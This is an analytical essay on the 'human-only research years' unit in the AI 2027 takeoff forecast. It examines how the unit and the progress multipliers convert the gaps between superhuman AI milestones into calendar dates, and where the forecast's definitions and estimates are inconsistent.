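# Human-only research years as a measure of the gaps between superhuman AI milestones

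## What the unit measures and where it came from

Human-only years measure the gap between two levels of AI capability. The gap is the number of years human researchers would need to get from the lower level to the higher one through software work alone, without AI speeding up their research. Some forecasters use the unit to study AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems go from helping with AI research to far outperforming people at every cognitive task.

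Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) makes the fullest use of the unit. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster. The forecast supplements *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story, told through dated events, about OpenBrain, a fictional company leading the AI race. Lifland later explained the method in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research. He said the forecast helped to space out the milestones in the story and otherwise mostly recorded the authors' reasoning.

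Human-only research years measure how long OpenBrain's human staff would take to cross a gap between AI milestones if they had to do the research themselves. For the last gap before superintelligence, the forecast's median estimate is 95 human-only years. The median estimate of the actual time needed is 0.16 years, about two months, because AI is forecast to make the research go 250 times faster at the start of the gap and 2,000 times faster at the end. This speedup shortens the actual time without changing the number of human-only years.

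Human-only research years are calendar years of work by a whole research staff, not person-years. A company with 1,000 researchers would need 95,000 person-years of work to close a gap of 95 human-only years.

### Software progress on a fixed stock of chips

The phrase "by software work alone" refers to Kokotajlo and Lifland's split of AI progress into hardware, meaning how much computing power a developer uses, and software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable systems. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress in a way that is easier to measure, as a reduction in the computing power needed in training to reach a given level of capability. For example, a new training method might match last year's model on a third of the chips, which frees the other two thirds for something better. The category is wider than the word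 "software" suggests. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) includes synthetic data, training environments and even improvements in research management.

Forecasters single out software because its feedback loop is fast. A company that finds a better training method can put the resulting AI to work on its own research almost immediately. A better chip has to wait for factories and data centres, which typically takes years, as Chan and colleagues point out. This difference is why forecasters are interested in a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do so faster, and years of advances happen in months without new hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that this is plausible even if the stock of hardware stops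 growing on the day AI can fully automate the research.

Holding computing power fixed isolates that loop, but it is also a simplification. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they lacked time to model growth in computing power, which they think would make a fast takeoff even more likely.

The authors estimate that about half of current AI progress comes from using more computing power in training. Because of the restriction, a human-only year would therefore bring roughly half as much progress as a recent year of AI research, even before good ideas became harder to find. This means that 19 human-only years represent less progress than AI made in the last 19 years.

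### The four milestones

The forecast has four milestones, with three gaps between them. A superhuman coder (SC) is an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but much faster and in many copies. Under the full definition, an AI company using 5% of its computing budget could run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's top coder. Coding does not include deciding which experiments to run, and people still do most of that at this stage. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing experiments, and meets the same standard for speed and number of copies.

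A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is better than the best human AI researcher by twice the gap between a company's median and best researchers, measured on a log scale. Doubling a gap on a log scale squares the ratio, so if the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, an SIAR's work is worth nine times the best researcher's, before counting its speed and its copies. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task. The relevant gap for ASI is between the median and best professionals in a whole field, rather than in one company.

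Similar numbers appear in an earlier interview study, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* Its interviewers asked AI researchers to imagine 30 digital copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the similarity is a coincidence, though they used the researchers' answers. The important difference is that the imagined copies keep the skills of the employees they replace, whereas every SAR is as good as the best researcher.

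Readers have had trouble with the scope of these definitions. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter was startled by the suggestion that an SAR must beat humans at basically everything except vision. Someone from the AI 2027 side replied that the milestones cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to make AIs better at AI research. Defining the milestones this broadly lengthens the gaps between them.

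### The basic relation and the headline numbers

To get from human-only years to dates, the forecast needs a second quantity. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than in the no-AI counterfactual, an imagined research programme that may not use AI to speed up its work. A multiplier of 5 means that one week with AI brings as much progress as five weeks without it. The basic relation is then a division:

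calendar time = human-only years / progress multiplier

Lifland gave an example in round numbers on the AXRP podcast. If humans would need three years to get from an SC to an SAR, and an SC makes research go five times faster, then getting there takes three fifths of a year, or a little over seven months.

The multiplier is the speedup in overall progress, which is much smaller than the speedup of the individual workers. An SC codes at least 30 times faster than the best human and runs as thousands of copies, yet Kokotajlo and Lifland give it a multiplier of only 5, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run and then decide what to try next.

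These are the forecast's main estimates, all on the assumption that the computing power for training does not grow:

| Milestone | Human-only years to the next milestone, median (80% interval) | Progress multiplier | Projected date, median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| SAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
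| SIAR | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| ASI | none | 2,000 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The three medians add up to 118 human-only years, and the projected dates run from March 2027 to April 2028, a span of 13 months.

With the table at hand one can check the two months for the last gap. At the SIAR's multiplier of 250, 95 years shrink to about four and a half months. At the ASI's multiplier of 2,000 they shrink to about two and a half weeks. The multiplier climbs from one value to the other during the crossing, and the authors' simulation, which fills in the values between, gives a median of about two months. (The projected dates for SIAR and ASI nevertheless lie five months apart. Medians of such lopsided distributions do not add up neatly, because the slow cases in each gap push back all the later dates.)

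The takeoff forecast's dates assume, without defending it, that OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder in March 2027, as it does in the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since added a note that 2027 was their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. If the superhuman coder arrives in another year, the distances between the milestones might still hold even though the dates do not.

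The 80% interval for the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that its upper end is probably too high, but they can imagine software progress nearly stalling before ASI if nobody adds chips. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they consider unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. They had also divided the parameters between them because they were short of time, so the result is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's, though both find the overall distributions plausible. The median of 95 years is best read as meaning that the gap is very probably more than a few years and possibly far more than a century.

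### Why count in human-only years

Kokotajlo and Lifland's numbers are rough, but they did not simply guess the calendar time, partly because such a guess mixes up how hard the remaining discoveries are with how strong the researchers making them will be. Human-only years measure the difficulty, including the diminishing returns that come from researchers picking the easy ideas first, while the multiplier measures the researchers' strength. They kept diminishing returns out of the multiplier on purpose, to keep the two questions separate. A reader who thinks they are too optimistic about AI researchers can then lower the multipliers and leave the gaps alone.

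On AXRP, Lifland called this "comparing like to like", meaning that the humans and the AIs face the same problem at the same stage. In his extreme example, an AI makes research go a million times faster than humans could. If it started work when algorithms were already close to the limit of efficiency, progress would be very slow because almost nothing would remain to be found. The multiplier would still be a million, because humans at that stage would be even slower. The same AI working today would make enormous progress.

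Readers can easily mistake a human-only year for a year of progress at today's pace. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, an outside analysis of the scenario, describes the speedup of 2,500 at the point where the story reaches ASI as "a decade's worth of progress every day or so", with a footnote explaining that this means a future decade without AI help. The AI 2027 team made this mistake in their companion forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. They took a doubled multiplier to mean that software would keep improving twice as fast as before, which Lifland now calls an error. The takeoff forecast avoids it, at least in principle, because the human-only years are supposed to account for diminishing returns already.

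Kokotajlo and Lifland's other reason is that they distrust earlier takeoff models on new kinds of ability, though they find them informative. These models, most notably one that Tom Davidson published in 2023, came from economics. They estimate how much past increases in research improved software efficiency, and assume the relationship will continue. But data on efficiency mostly measure how much less computing power it now takes to match an old system. They may show little about what it takes to do something the old methods could not have done with any amount of computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and never play as well as the top computer engines.

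With named milestones, one can instead ask what a superhuman coder would still lack as a researcher, whether new training environments would supply it or a scientific discovery would be needed, and how long people have taken to overcome similar obstacles before. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden similarly describe the AI 2027 method as relying less on estimates of the returns to software research and more on how long humans would need without AI.

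The contrast holds for the gap from SC to SAR, where the 4 years come from thinking through what might be missing. It is much weaker for the two longest distances in the table, 19 and 95 years, which come from a formula for diminishing returns in the style of Davidson's model. That is the kind of economic reasoning the unit was meant to complement. Asking about named capabilities also has a drawback, because nobody has ever observed a human staff getting from an SC to an SAR without using the SC. Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness is that it is hard to know how to ask about the human-only years at all.

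The same group replaced the method in December 2025 with the *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), which accounts for growth in computing power and gives a slower median takeoff.

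## The imagined research programme without AI help

Human-only years and the progress multiplier both refer to an imagined research programme that nobody will ever run. Dividing the years by the multiplier gives calendar time only if both refer to the same programme, so the programme's rules need to be checked before the numbers.

### What the human staff may and may not do

For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that a superhuman coder (SC) already exists and that human researchers have to build a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) without using the SC to speed up their work. The researchers keep the same chips and hire nobody, and no training run may use more total computation than the one that produced the SC. The exercise restarts at each later milestone, so in the last gap the researchers have a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and must build artificial superintelligence (ASI)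 without its help.

The ban on AI still allows what the authors call a "static role" in training and in experiments. The staff may use the SC to generate synthetic data (artificial training examples) or for distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. They may also experiment on it, since people can hardly do AI research without AIs to experiment on. But the SC may not improve the training process, choose experiments or write the code for them. For example, it could produce a million solved programming problems for the next model to learn from, but a human would have to decide that such problems were worth having, write the program that requests them and judge whether they helped.

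The forecast draws the line there so that the multiplier captures AI's contribution to the work that human researchers now do. Gains from synthetic data are available with or without AI help, so they reduce the number of human-only years and do not change the multiplier. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one of the forecast's authors was unsure whether this was the right choice.

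This distinction gets harder to maintain as the AI gets better. Suppose the staff test how well an SAR designs experiments. The rules permit this because the SAR is the subject of the test, but the staff would have to ignore the excellent experiment designs it produces. Or suppose an SIAR writes thousands of research papers as training material. The next model would learn from ideas that no human had. The authors also think that if SCs build richer training environments, the simulated tasks in which an AI practises, this should count towards the SC's multiplier. The baseline therefore includes training examples written by an AI, but not AI work on the tasks those examples come from, which counts as speedup. That is workable for an SC, but with an SIAR a large share of the progress could be counted as either baseline or speedup.

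The definition also leaves a smaller ambiguity about which AIs are banned. One version rules out only "post-2024 AIs", which would let the staff use the chatbots and coding assistants of 2024. This probably matters little, since the 2024 tools cannot have added much if the speedup from AI in early 2025 was only between 1.03 and 1.3, as the team's companion forecast estimated.

### Two descriptions of one programme

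An appendix gives the rules for the multiplier, and Kokotajlo and Lifland refer readers to it for details of the human-only scenario, but the two descriptions differ. The human-only scenario fixes the number of researchers, whereas the appendix gives the company without AI the staff and computing power it would have if current growth trends continued and nobody automated any research. The appendix also limits growth in computing power to a small amount, perhaps 1%, and sets the same limit for the largest training run.

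Read literally, the appendix both allows and forbids growth in computing power. It most likely means that the trends determine how many chips the company has when the comparison starts, and that the 1% limit applies from then on. This reading makes the two descriptions consistent on hardware but leaves the question open for staff, because the appendix sets no such limit on hiring.

Whether hiring matters depends partly on how long the comparison runs. At a multiplier of 5, one week with AI equals five weeks without it, and a company hires hardly anyone in five weeks. At a multiplier of 2,000, one week with AI equals 2,000 weeks without it, or 38 years, and a company that kept growing at recent rates for that long would be enormous. Comparing shorter periods, such as one hour with AI against twelve weeks without, avoids this problem. The multiplier is then the ratio of two speeds at one moment,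 so the imagined staff's later growth does not matter.

But the size of the staff at that moment still matters. If a fixed staff would cross a gap in 4 years, and a staff growing on trend would work 1.5 times as fast on average, the growing staff would need about 2.7 years. A company with AI that works 5 times as fast as the growing staff would finish in a little over six months. A forecaster who instead divided the fixed staff's 4 years by 5 would get almost ten months.

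Taken at face value, the mismatch between the two descriptions makes takeoff look slower than the authors' assumptions imply. The effect is probably small in their median forecast, because takeoff lasts only 13 months and both staffs start the same size. It could be large in cases where takeoff lasts decades.

I would worry more about an error in the opposite direction, which comes from where the estimates of human-only years originate.

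Kokotajlo and Lifland judge that people would need years rather than decades to overcome a scientific obstacle between SC and SAR, citing the past decade of progress in game-playing AI. But growing computing power also contributed to recent AI progress, and the imagined staff have to work without that growth. They would need longer, so the estimate of human-only years may be too low and the forecast takeoff too fast.

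The companion forecast of the SC's arrival clearly has this problem. The Amdahl's Law post listed the forecast's estimates for the period before the SC, 30 to 75 months in total, as "human-only, software-only" time. Lifland replied that they include recent levels of growth in computing power. Those months are therefore in a different unit from the 118 human-only years, and adding the two would be a mistake.

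The authors also count human-only years inconsistently. They measure the research done before the milestones in years of work by a staff of 2025 size, and their formula for diminishing returns adds each human-only year to that total as one year. If the staff of 2027 is larger, each year of its work should add more than one year to the total, and correcting for this would lengthen the later gaps. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project described human-only time as the time needed by "the current human labor pool", but this leaves unclear which year's staff it means.

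As defined, the two numbers in the division are therefore based on different counterfactuals. The resulting errors might change the answer for the first gap by half, which is small compared with the authors' uncertainty about the later gaps.

### Why the baseline belongs to a fictional company

Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected the seemingly simpler method of comparing each real company with itself, with and without its AI, because a company could then raise its multiplier by dismissing people. Suppose AIs do nearly all the research at a company with 1,000 human researchers, and the company dismisses 900 of them. Its research barely slows down. But if the remaining 100 researchers, without AI, would work a third as fast as the full staff, the multiplier triples, say from 25 to 75, even though the AI has not changed.

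Extra chips would cause a similar problem. The authors expect AIs to make better use of large amounts of computing power than people can, so adding chips would also raise the multiplier.

The baseline for every company's AI is the fictional company OpenBrain, with the staff and chips it would have if historical growth had continued without automation. To find another company's multiplier, one imagines OpenBrain using that company's latest AI and compares the result with OpenBrain working without AI. If the comparison requires extra human researchers, they get time to adapt to the company and its AIs, so that being new does not put them at a disadvantage.

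The milestone definitions follow the same rule. The number of agents an SC has to run as depends on the number of human researchers. The authors use the staff numbers they projected in 2025, because otherwise a company that had dismissed most of its researchers could meet the definition with far fewer agents.

The drawback of the fixed baseline is that the multiplier describes an AI rather than any company that uses it. A firm half the size of OpenBrain might get a larger or smaller speedup from the same system, so a speedup measured at a real firm cannot be used directly in the division. If the 2025 projection of OpenBrain's staff is wrong, every multiplier is wrong too. The authors concede that the rules seem inelegant and call the fixed baseline the least bad solution they have found. It seems better than the alternative, because a measure of AI progress that jumps when a company lays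 people off would be useless for forecasting.

The AI Futures Project later tried other baselines. Its December 2025 model replaced the SC as the main coding milestone with the automated coder, an AI that could take over from all the human coders at a present-day company and keep research going as fast as those coders would without AI. By August 2026 the group was describing the automated coder as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A real company could face that choice, so nobody has to imagine a fictional staff, but the choice only marks a threshold and doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

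### Counting diminishing returns once

If Kokotajlo and Lifland had included diminishing returns in the multiplier as well as in the human-only years, they would have counted the same slowdown twice.

Suppose humans would cross a gap in 5 years if ideas stayed as easy to find as they are at the start, but need 19 years because ideas get harder to find. An AI that works 25 times faster than humans on the same problems would need 19/25 of a year, or about nine months. A forecaster who also cut the multiplier from 25 to 6.6 because ideas had become harder to find would count that difficulty twice, since the 19 years already include it. The resulting estimate of almost three years would be about two years too long.

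The multiplier does account for the limits that computing power puts on AI. Waiting for an experiment to finish slows an AI down, however easy it is to find the next idea.

A second, more technical reason was that a multiplier adjusted for diminishing returns would depend heavily on how one measures progress, such as whether one takes the logarithm. Suppose software efficiency doubles once a year without AI and five times a year with it. After a year, efficiency has risen by 100% without AI and by 3,100% with it, so progress with AI seems 31 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, it is 5 times faster. Comparing times avoids this problem, because the company without AI needs five years to get where the company with AI gets in one, whichever scale is used.

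Unforeseen delays also belong in the human-only years. The Amdahl's Law post cited Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. A commenter replied that such delays affect humans and AIs alike, so they cancel out of the multiplier but still apply to the human-only years. A forecaster who suspects that the gap estimates allow too little for unforeseen complications should therefore lengthen the gaps and leave the multipliers unchanged.

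This arrangement makes the result depend heavily on the human-only years. For the gap from SC to SAR, the authors tried to allow for diminishing returns in their intuitions about how long the work would take, without calculating them. If those intuitions reflect today's pace too closely, no later step in the calculation corrects them.

### Milestones that people could never reach

Another commenter on the Amdahl's Law post suggested that an SAR might reach ASI in far fewer than 100 human-equivalent years, because it might be good at whatever part of research people are especially bad at. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definitions, this would raise the multiplier but leave the human-only years unchanged, since those measure how long people would take without AI. In the extreme case, the gap contains a step that people could never take, so the human-only years and the multiplier are both infinite.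 Their ratio is then undefined, and it can't tell us whether the AI would need an afternoon or a century for that step.

The authors expect that AIs will eventually make discoveries that human civilisation never could have made, just as humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could have. They write that they "aren't sure how to handle this conceptually".

The problem is narrower than it first appears, because people can build systems that outperform them. In the paper's chess example, human programmers built engines that Magnus Carlsen could never match. Human-only years measure how long people would take to build a system. Even if ASI were far beyond any person at every task, people could still create it, given long enough.

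An infinite gap breaks the division only if AIs could find a method that people would never find. Perhaps no software could produce ASI on the chips that trained the SC. The human-only years would then be infinite, but AIs would fail as well, and the multiplier could stay finite. Dividing infinity by a multiplier of 2,000 gives infinity, which is the right answer.

The same confusion can arise with finite numbers. The forecast uses the same multipliers for the last gap however long the gap is, though the authors list uncertainty about the multipliers among the things they lacked time to model. At the upper end of the 80% interval, a million human-only years therefore become at least 500 calendar years, since the highest multiplier is 2,000. This makes sense if software progress has nearly stalled for everyone, which is the possibility the authors have in mind. But the same figure could mean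 that people are not clever enough to finish sooner, in which case the multiplier should be far above 2,000 and AIs might finish within months.

*AI 2027* responds by discussing even larger multipliers. It has the multiplier reach 1,000,000 by 2035 and suggests reading that figure as a mixture. AI research would go 1,000 times faster than human research in some domains, much faster still in others, and infinitely faster in others, so that in effect it "averages out" to a million.

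An ordinary average with an infinite value in it is infinite. A harmonic mean can stay finite because it averages the time work takes rather than its speed, and infinitely fast domains add no time. If AI is 1,000 times faster in some domains and infinitely faster in all the others, the harmonic mean is a million when the slower domains have 0.1% of the weight. But converting human-only years into calendar time requires weighting each domain by its share of the human time, and the domains that are impossible for humans would take up all of it. One could weight the domains by importance instead, but that would give a rough index of how far AI research has outgrown human research, and dividing human-only years by that index would not give a date.

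Under the averaging reply, a very large multiplier makes sense as a figure of speech, but human-only years still don't work as a unit. For a step that people could never take, a forecaster has to estimate the AI's time directly, and human-only years were supposed to replace that kind of guess.

This makes little difference to the median forecast. Such a step is most likely to fall in the last gap, and the authors' median calendar time for that gap is only two months, so even an infinite multiplier there could bring ASI forward by no more than two months. The error could be larger in the slow cases, where the forecast may assign centuries to work that AIs would finish quickly.

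### When nobody works without AI

Milestones beyond human reach become a problem late in takeoff. Research without AI is already hard to observe, because fewer and fewer software developers are willing to work without it.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found this out when it tried to repeat an experiment. In early 2025 it had paid experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second round in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study, who contributed more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks done with AI took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

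METR does not trust these results, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from them. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, though the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, so the experiment missed cases where AI saved the most time. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR had disallowed AI. METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true effect.

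These were open-source developers, and the speedup of individual tasks is not the progress multiplier. But people who work without AI are probably no easier to find at AI companies. The Decoder, a news site, quotes an employee of the AI company Anthropic who had not personally written any code for about five months.

The meaning of a ban on AI is also less clear now. If a company took AI away from its researchers tomorrow, they would be out of practice and stuck with projects they had planned around AI, so the comparison would exaggerate what AI contributes. A staff that had never had AI would have kept its old skills and chosen different projects. Kokotajlo and Lifland's rules give newly hired researchers time to adapt, which suggests the two authors have a well-prepared staff in mind, but no company has such a staff to compare itself with.

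Researchers can still ask people to imagine working without AI. METR (2026) asked workers to estimate how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work around March 2026. Such surveys are cheap, but the respondents no longer work without AI and have to imagine the comparison, and METR's first experiment showed that developers' estimates of their own speedup can be quite unreliable. A controlled comparison of the same researchers with and without AI would be much more informative, as METR said of AI research in general, according to The Decoder, but it is hard to organise.

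The remaining option is to use past progress as the baseline. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR did this when it compared Anthropic's recent progress with the rate before October 2025. An older baseline includes less AI help, but the staff, chips and open problems have changed more since then.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, ran into a version of this problem in its own model. Until the August 2026 update, the model assumed that present-day AI progress was as fast as it would be with only humans doing the research. The group dropped this assumption as "increasingly false". It had made the forecast too fast, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months. The old model assumes that human researchers alone are behind this and that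 they improve the underlying technology by 1 unit in four months, so a doubling requires 1 unit of improvement. In reality, AI is already helping, the technology improves by 1.2 units in four months, and a doubling requires 1.2 units. When the model then adds AI help to its projection, it gets 1.2 units every four months and predicts a doubling every 3.3 months instead of every four, because it has counted the AI help twice.

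To correct for this, the group needs to estimate how much AI is speeding up research today. But that speedup is defined relative to the pace of research without AI, which is what the correction is meant to recover. Forecasters can observe only the actual pace of research, which is the product of the two. When AI added almost nothing, the observed pace was a good approximation of the human-only pace. Now a forecaster has to estimate either the speedup or the human-only pace by some other means before calculating the other from the data.

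## Estimating the human-only years in each gap

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the first gap, from superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR), case by case. The main input to their formula for the two later gaps is the length of roughly that same stretch, so an initial guess of a few years determines most of the headline figure of 118 years.

### From SC to SAR

The estimate for the first gap combines four possibilities:

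| What stands between SC and SAR | Probability | Human-only years, median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or very little | 15% | 0 |
| New training environments that need no more computing power than the SC's | 25% | 2 (1 to 4) |
| New training environments that need much more computing power | 30% | about 5 (2 to 15) |
| A scientific problem | 30% | about 5 (2 to 15) |

The 15% chance of no gap rests on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. People have been bad at guessing which skills AI will acquire last, so research might turn out to be no harder for AI than coding. The SC's training might carry over to research. Or great engineers and great scientists might share the same habits, such as noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know. These arguments show that a zero gap is possible, but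 they give no reason to choose 15% over 5% or 40%.

If there is a gap, it may be because the SC has never practised research. The staff would then build environments where it could practise. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine exercises in which an AI manages a team of SCs, replicates a paper, or predicts an experiment's result in advance. In another, an AI whose training data end six months ago has to name the most promising breakthroughs since then.

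The difficulty is marking the answers, because often nobody knows what good research would have looked like. The authors reply that an SC must already have overcome a similar problem, since it writes code that faithfully captures what a scientist had in mind, which no automatic test can check. The same methods might work for research with some tinkering.

Later evidence gives this some support. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. These tasks are close to the imagined exercises, so at least part of research taste (skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them) can be graded. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days, so by September 2026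 AI had not clearly reached even the start of this gap.

In the two-year case, the new environments take no more compute to run than the SC's, so the staff only have to design, build and test them. In the first five-year case, they take more, because an SAR might have to practise leading large teams for what it would experience as years, whereas an SC may have trained on medium-sized coding projects that last months from the AI's point of view. The imagined staff cannot buy more chips, so they would have to make training more efficient until they had enough compute for this.

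The five-year estimate therefore implies an unstated guess about how much more compute the practice would take. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. At that pace, training would need about 10,000 times less compute after five years. At half that pace, which seems possible for a staff that never gets new chips, it would need about 100 times less.

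The remaining 30% covers cases where more practice would not help. The SC's learning algorithm might need a huge number of examples, or a clear right answer for each one. An AI can learn to code that way, but a research scientist may have to learn from a handful of experiments. In that case, the staff would have to invent a new method.

Kokotajlo and Lifland support their guess of years rather than decades by citing the progress from AlphaGo to EfficientZero. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned from an enormous number of games. EfficientZero learned to play Atari video games at a human level from about two hours of play each. The comparison is relevant because learning from few examples is one of the obstacles they have in mind. They describe the interval as about a decade, but AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and EfficientZero appeared in 2021. That makes the interval five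 or six years, which is closer to their median.

The example is still only one success, chosen with hindsight. Obstacles that researchers have not overcome have no end date, so a list of the ones they did overcome makes obstacles look shorter-lived than they are. Games also give the learner a score, which research often lacks.

The authors also make an argument that depends on the SC arriving in March 2027. They think most obstacles that could block an SAR in 2027 would also have blocked an SC, so if an SC exists by then, few deep obstacles probably remain. The inference seems fair, but it ties the estimate to an early date, because an SC that arrived in the mid-2030s would be much weaker evidence that the remaining steps are easy.

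Kokotajlo and Lifland keep the 15% chance of zero separate and approximate the other three cases with a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a log scale. It has a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10. Including the chance of zero lowers the median to about 3.4 years. Mixing the three distributions directly puts the 90th percentile at 12 or 13 years instead of 10, so the lognormal gives slightly less weight to the slow cases. Elsewhere Kokotajlo and Lifland give the 90th percentile as 20 years, which has a large effect on the next gap.

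### From SAR to SIAR

An SAR already does the whole job of the best human researcher, so listing what it lacks compared with a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is hard. Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate instead. They estimate how much work it takes to get from an automated median researcher, an AI as good as the middle-ranking researcher at OpenBrain, to an SAR. They then calculate how much more work it would take to advance twice that far beyond the SAR, to an SIAR.

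One assumption behind the estimate is that the value of researchers' work within the company follows a lognormal distribution, so equal ratios of value count as equal distances. Another is that each doubling of the research stock, the total research effort so far, multiplies the value of the AI's work by the same amount. The calculation accounts for diminishing returns because each doubling takes longer than the last.

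Let S be the research stock when the automated median researcher arrives, and x the human-only years from there to an SAR. Over those years the stock grows from S to S + x, by a factor of (S + x)/S. By definition, the distance from SAR to SIAR is twice the distance from the median researcher to the SAR. The stock therefore has to grow by the same factor two more times:

stock at SIAR = (S + x) × ((S + x)/S)²

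Subtracting the S + x years of work already done gives the gap:

years from SAR to SIAR = (S + x) × [((S + x)/S)² − 1]

The authors set S at 10 years and the median of x at 5. The stock then grows from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. Two more increases by that factor take it from 15 to 33.75, so the next gap is 18.75 years, which they round to 19. If x were 10, the stock would double from 10 to 20 and then have to quadruple to 80, so the next gap would be 60 years, more than three times as long.

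The 5 years are the 4 years from SC to SAR plus a little for the gap between the automated median researcher and the SC. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the two to arrive close together. They assume the SC's research taste is only at the 25th percentile of the company's staff, but its coding partly makes up for that. They estimate the gap at up to three calendar months, which they convert to up to three human-only years. At the SC's multiplier of 5, three months would be only 15 months of human-only time, but the discrepancy hardly changes the median.

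The discrepancy in the 90th percentile matters more. The 80% interval for x is 1 to 25 years, which builds on the figure of 20 years for the first gap. The formula converts these endpoints to gaps of 2.3 and about 390 years, close to the published interval of 2.3 to 380. If the intended figure is instead the 10 years in the paper's own table, the upper end of x falls to about 13 years and the upper end of the gap to about 100, nearly three quarters below the published value.

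### How much the guessed stock matters

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the 10 years of research stock as a quick estimate. It covers the work done before 2025, measured in years of work by a staff the size of 2025's, plus the time from then until early 2027. The table shows how the result changes with other guesses. Its last column gives the returns parameter r implied by each pair of guesses, where r is the number of times research productivity doubles when the stock doubles once.

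| Stock S | Years x to SAR | Years from SAR to SIAR | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 14 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 19 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 2.3 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 160 | 1.0 |

Five more years of work would use up a large share of the easy ideas if the stock is small, but would barely make ideas harder to find if it is very large. In the latter case, the gap would shrink towards 10 years, which is twice x.

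A stock as small as 1.2 years can be derived from one company's hiring. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives a growth rate for OpenAI's staff that works out at about 2.3-fold a year. If a staff had always grown that fast, all the work in its history would equal what its current members do in 1.2 years. S could therefore be close to 1.2 if one measures both past and future work in years of the 2027 staff, though Ho and Whitfill do not do this.

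This is an extreme case, because companies also build on research done elsewhere, and that research has probably grown more slowly. The true stock should be larger than 1.2, though it is hard to say by how much. The gap ranges from 14 to 160 years across these guesses, so the stock needs a careful estimate.

The authors also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, three of whom estimated the gap from SAR to SIAR, assuming an SAR arrives in 2027. Their combined estimate was 11.5 human-only years, with a range of 1.75 to 27.

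The medians are fairly close, since the formula would give 11.5 years if x were 3.6 instead of 5, but the chances of a very long gap differ greatly. If the forecasters' range is an 80% interval, like the authors' own, they gave about a 10% chance to a gap longer than 27 years, while the formula gives more than 40% under the authors' distribution for x. Three forecasters are too few to be conclusive, but their answers suggest that the long tail comes more from the formula than from any general expectation that the work would take centuries.

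### From SIAR to ASI

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must excel at every cognitive task, and its definition compares it with a whole profession rather than one company's staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure both requirements in jumps, where one jump is the distance from SAR to SIAR.

They estimate that the comparison with a whole profession adds slightly less than one jump. If the distance from a company's median researcher to its best is one step on a log scale, an SIAR is two steps above the best human. If the median professional in the field is about as good as the company's worst researcher, and the worst is as far below the company's median as the best is above it, the field's median is two steps below the best human. ASI must be above the best human by twice that distance, or four steps. That puts it two steps above the SIAR, which is one jump.

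The authors reduce the estimate slightly because they think the median professional is somewhat better than the company's worst researcher. They also doubt that the worst researcher is as far below the company's median as the best is above it, because companies try not to hire people far below their median. If the worst is closer to the median, the jump is even shorter.

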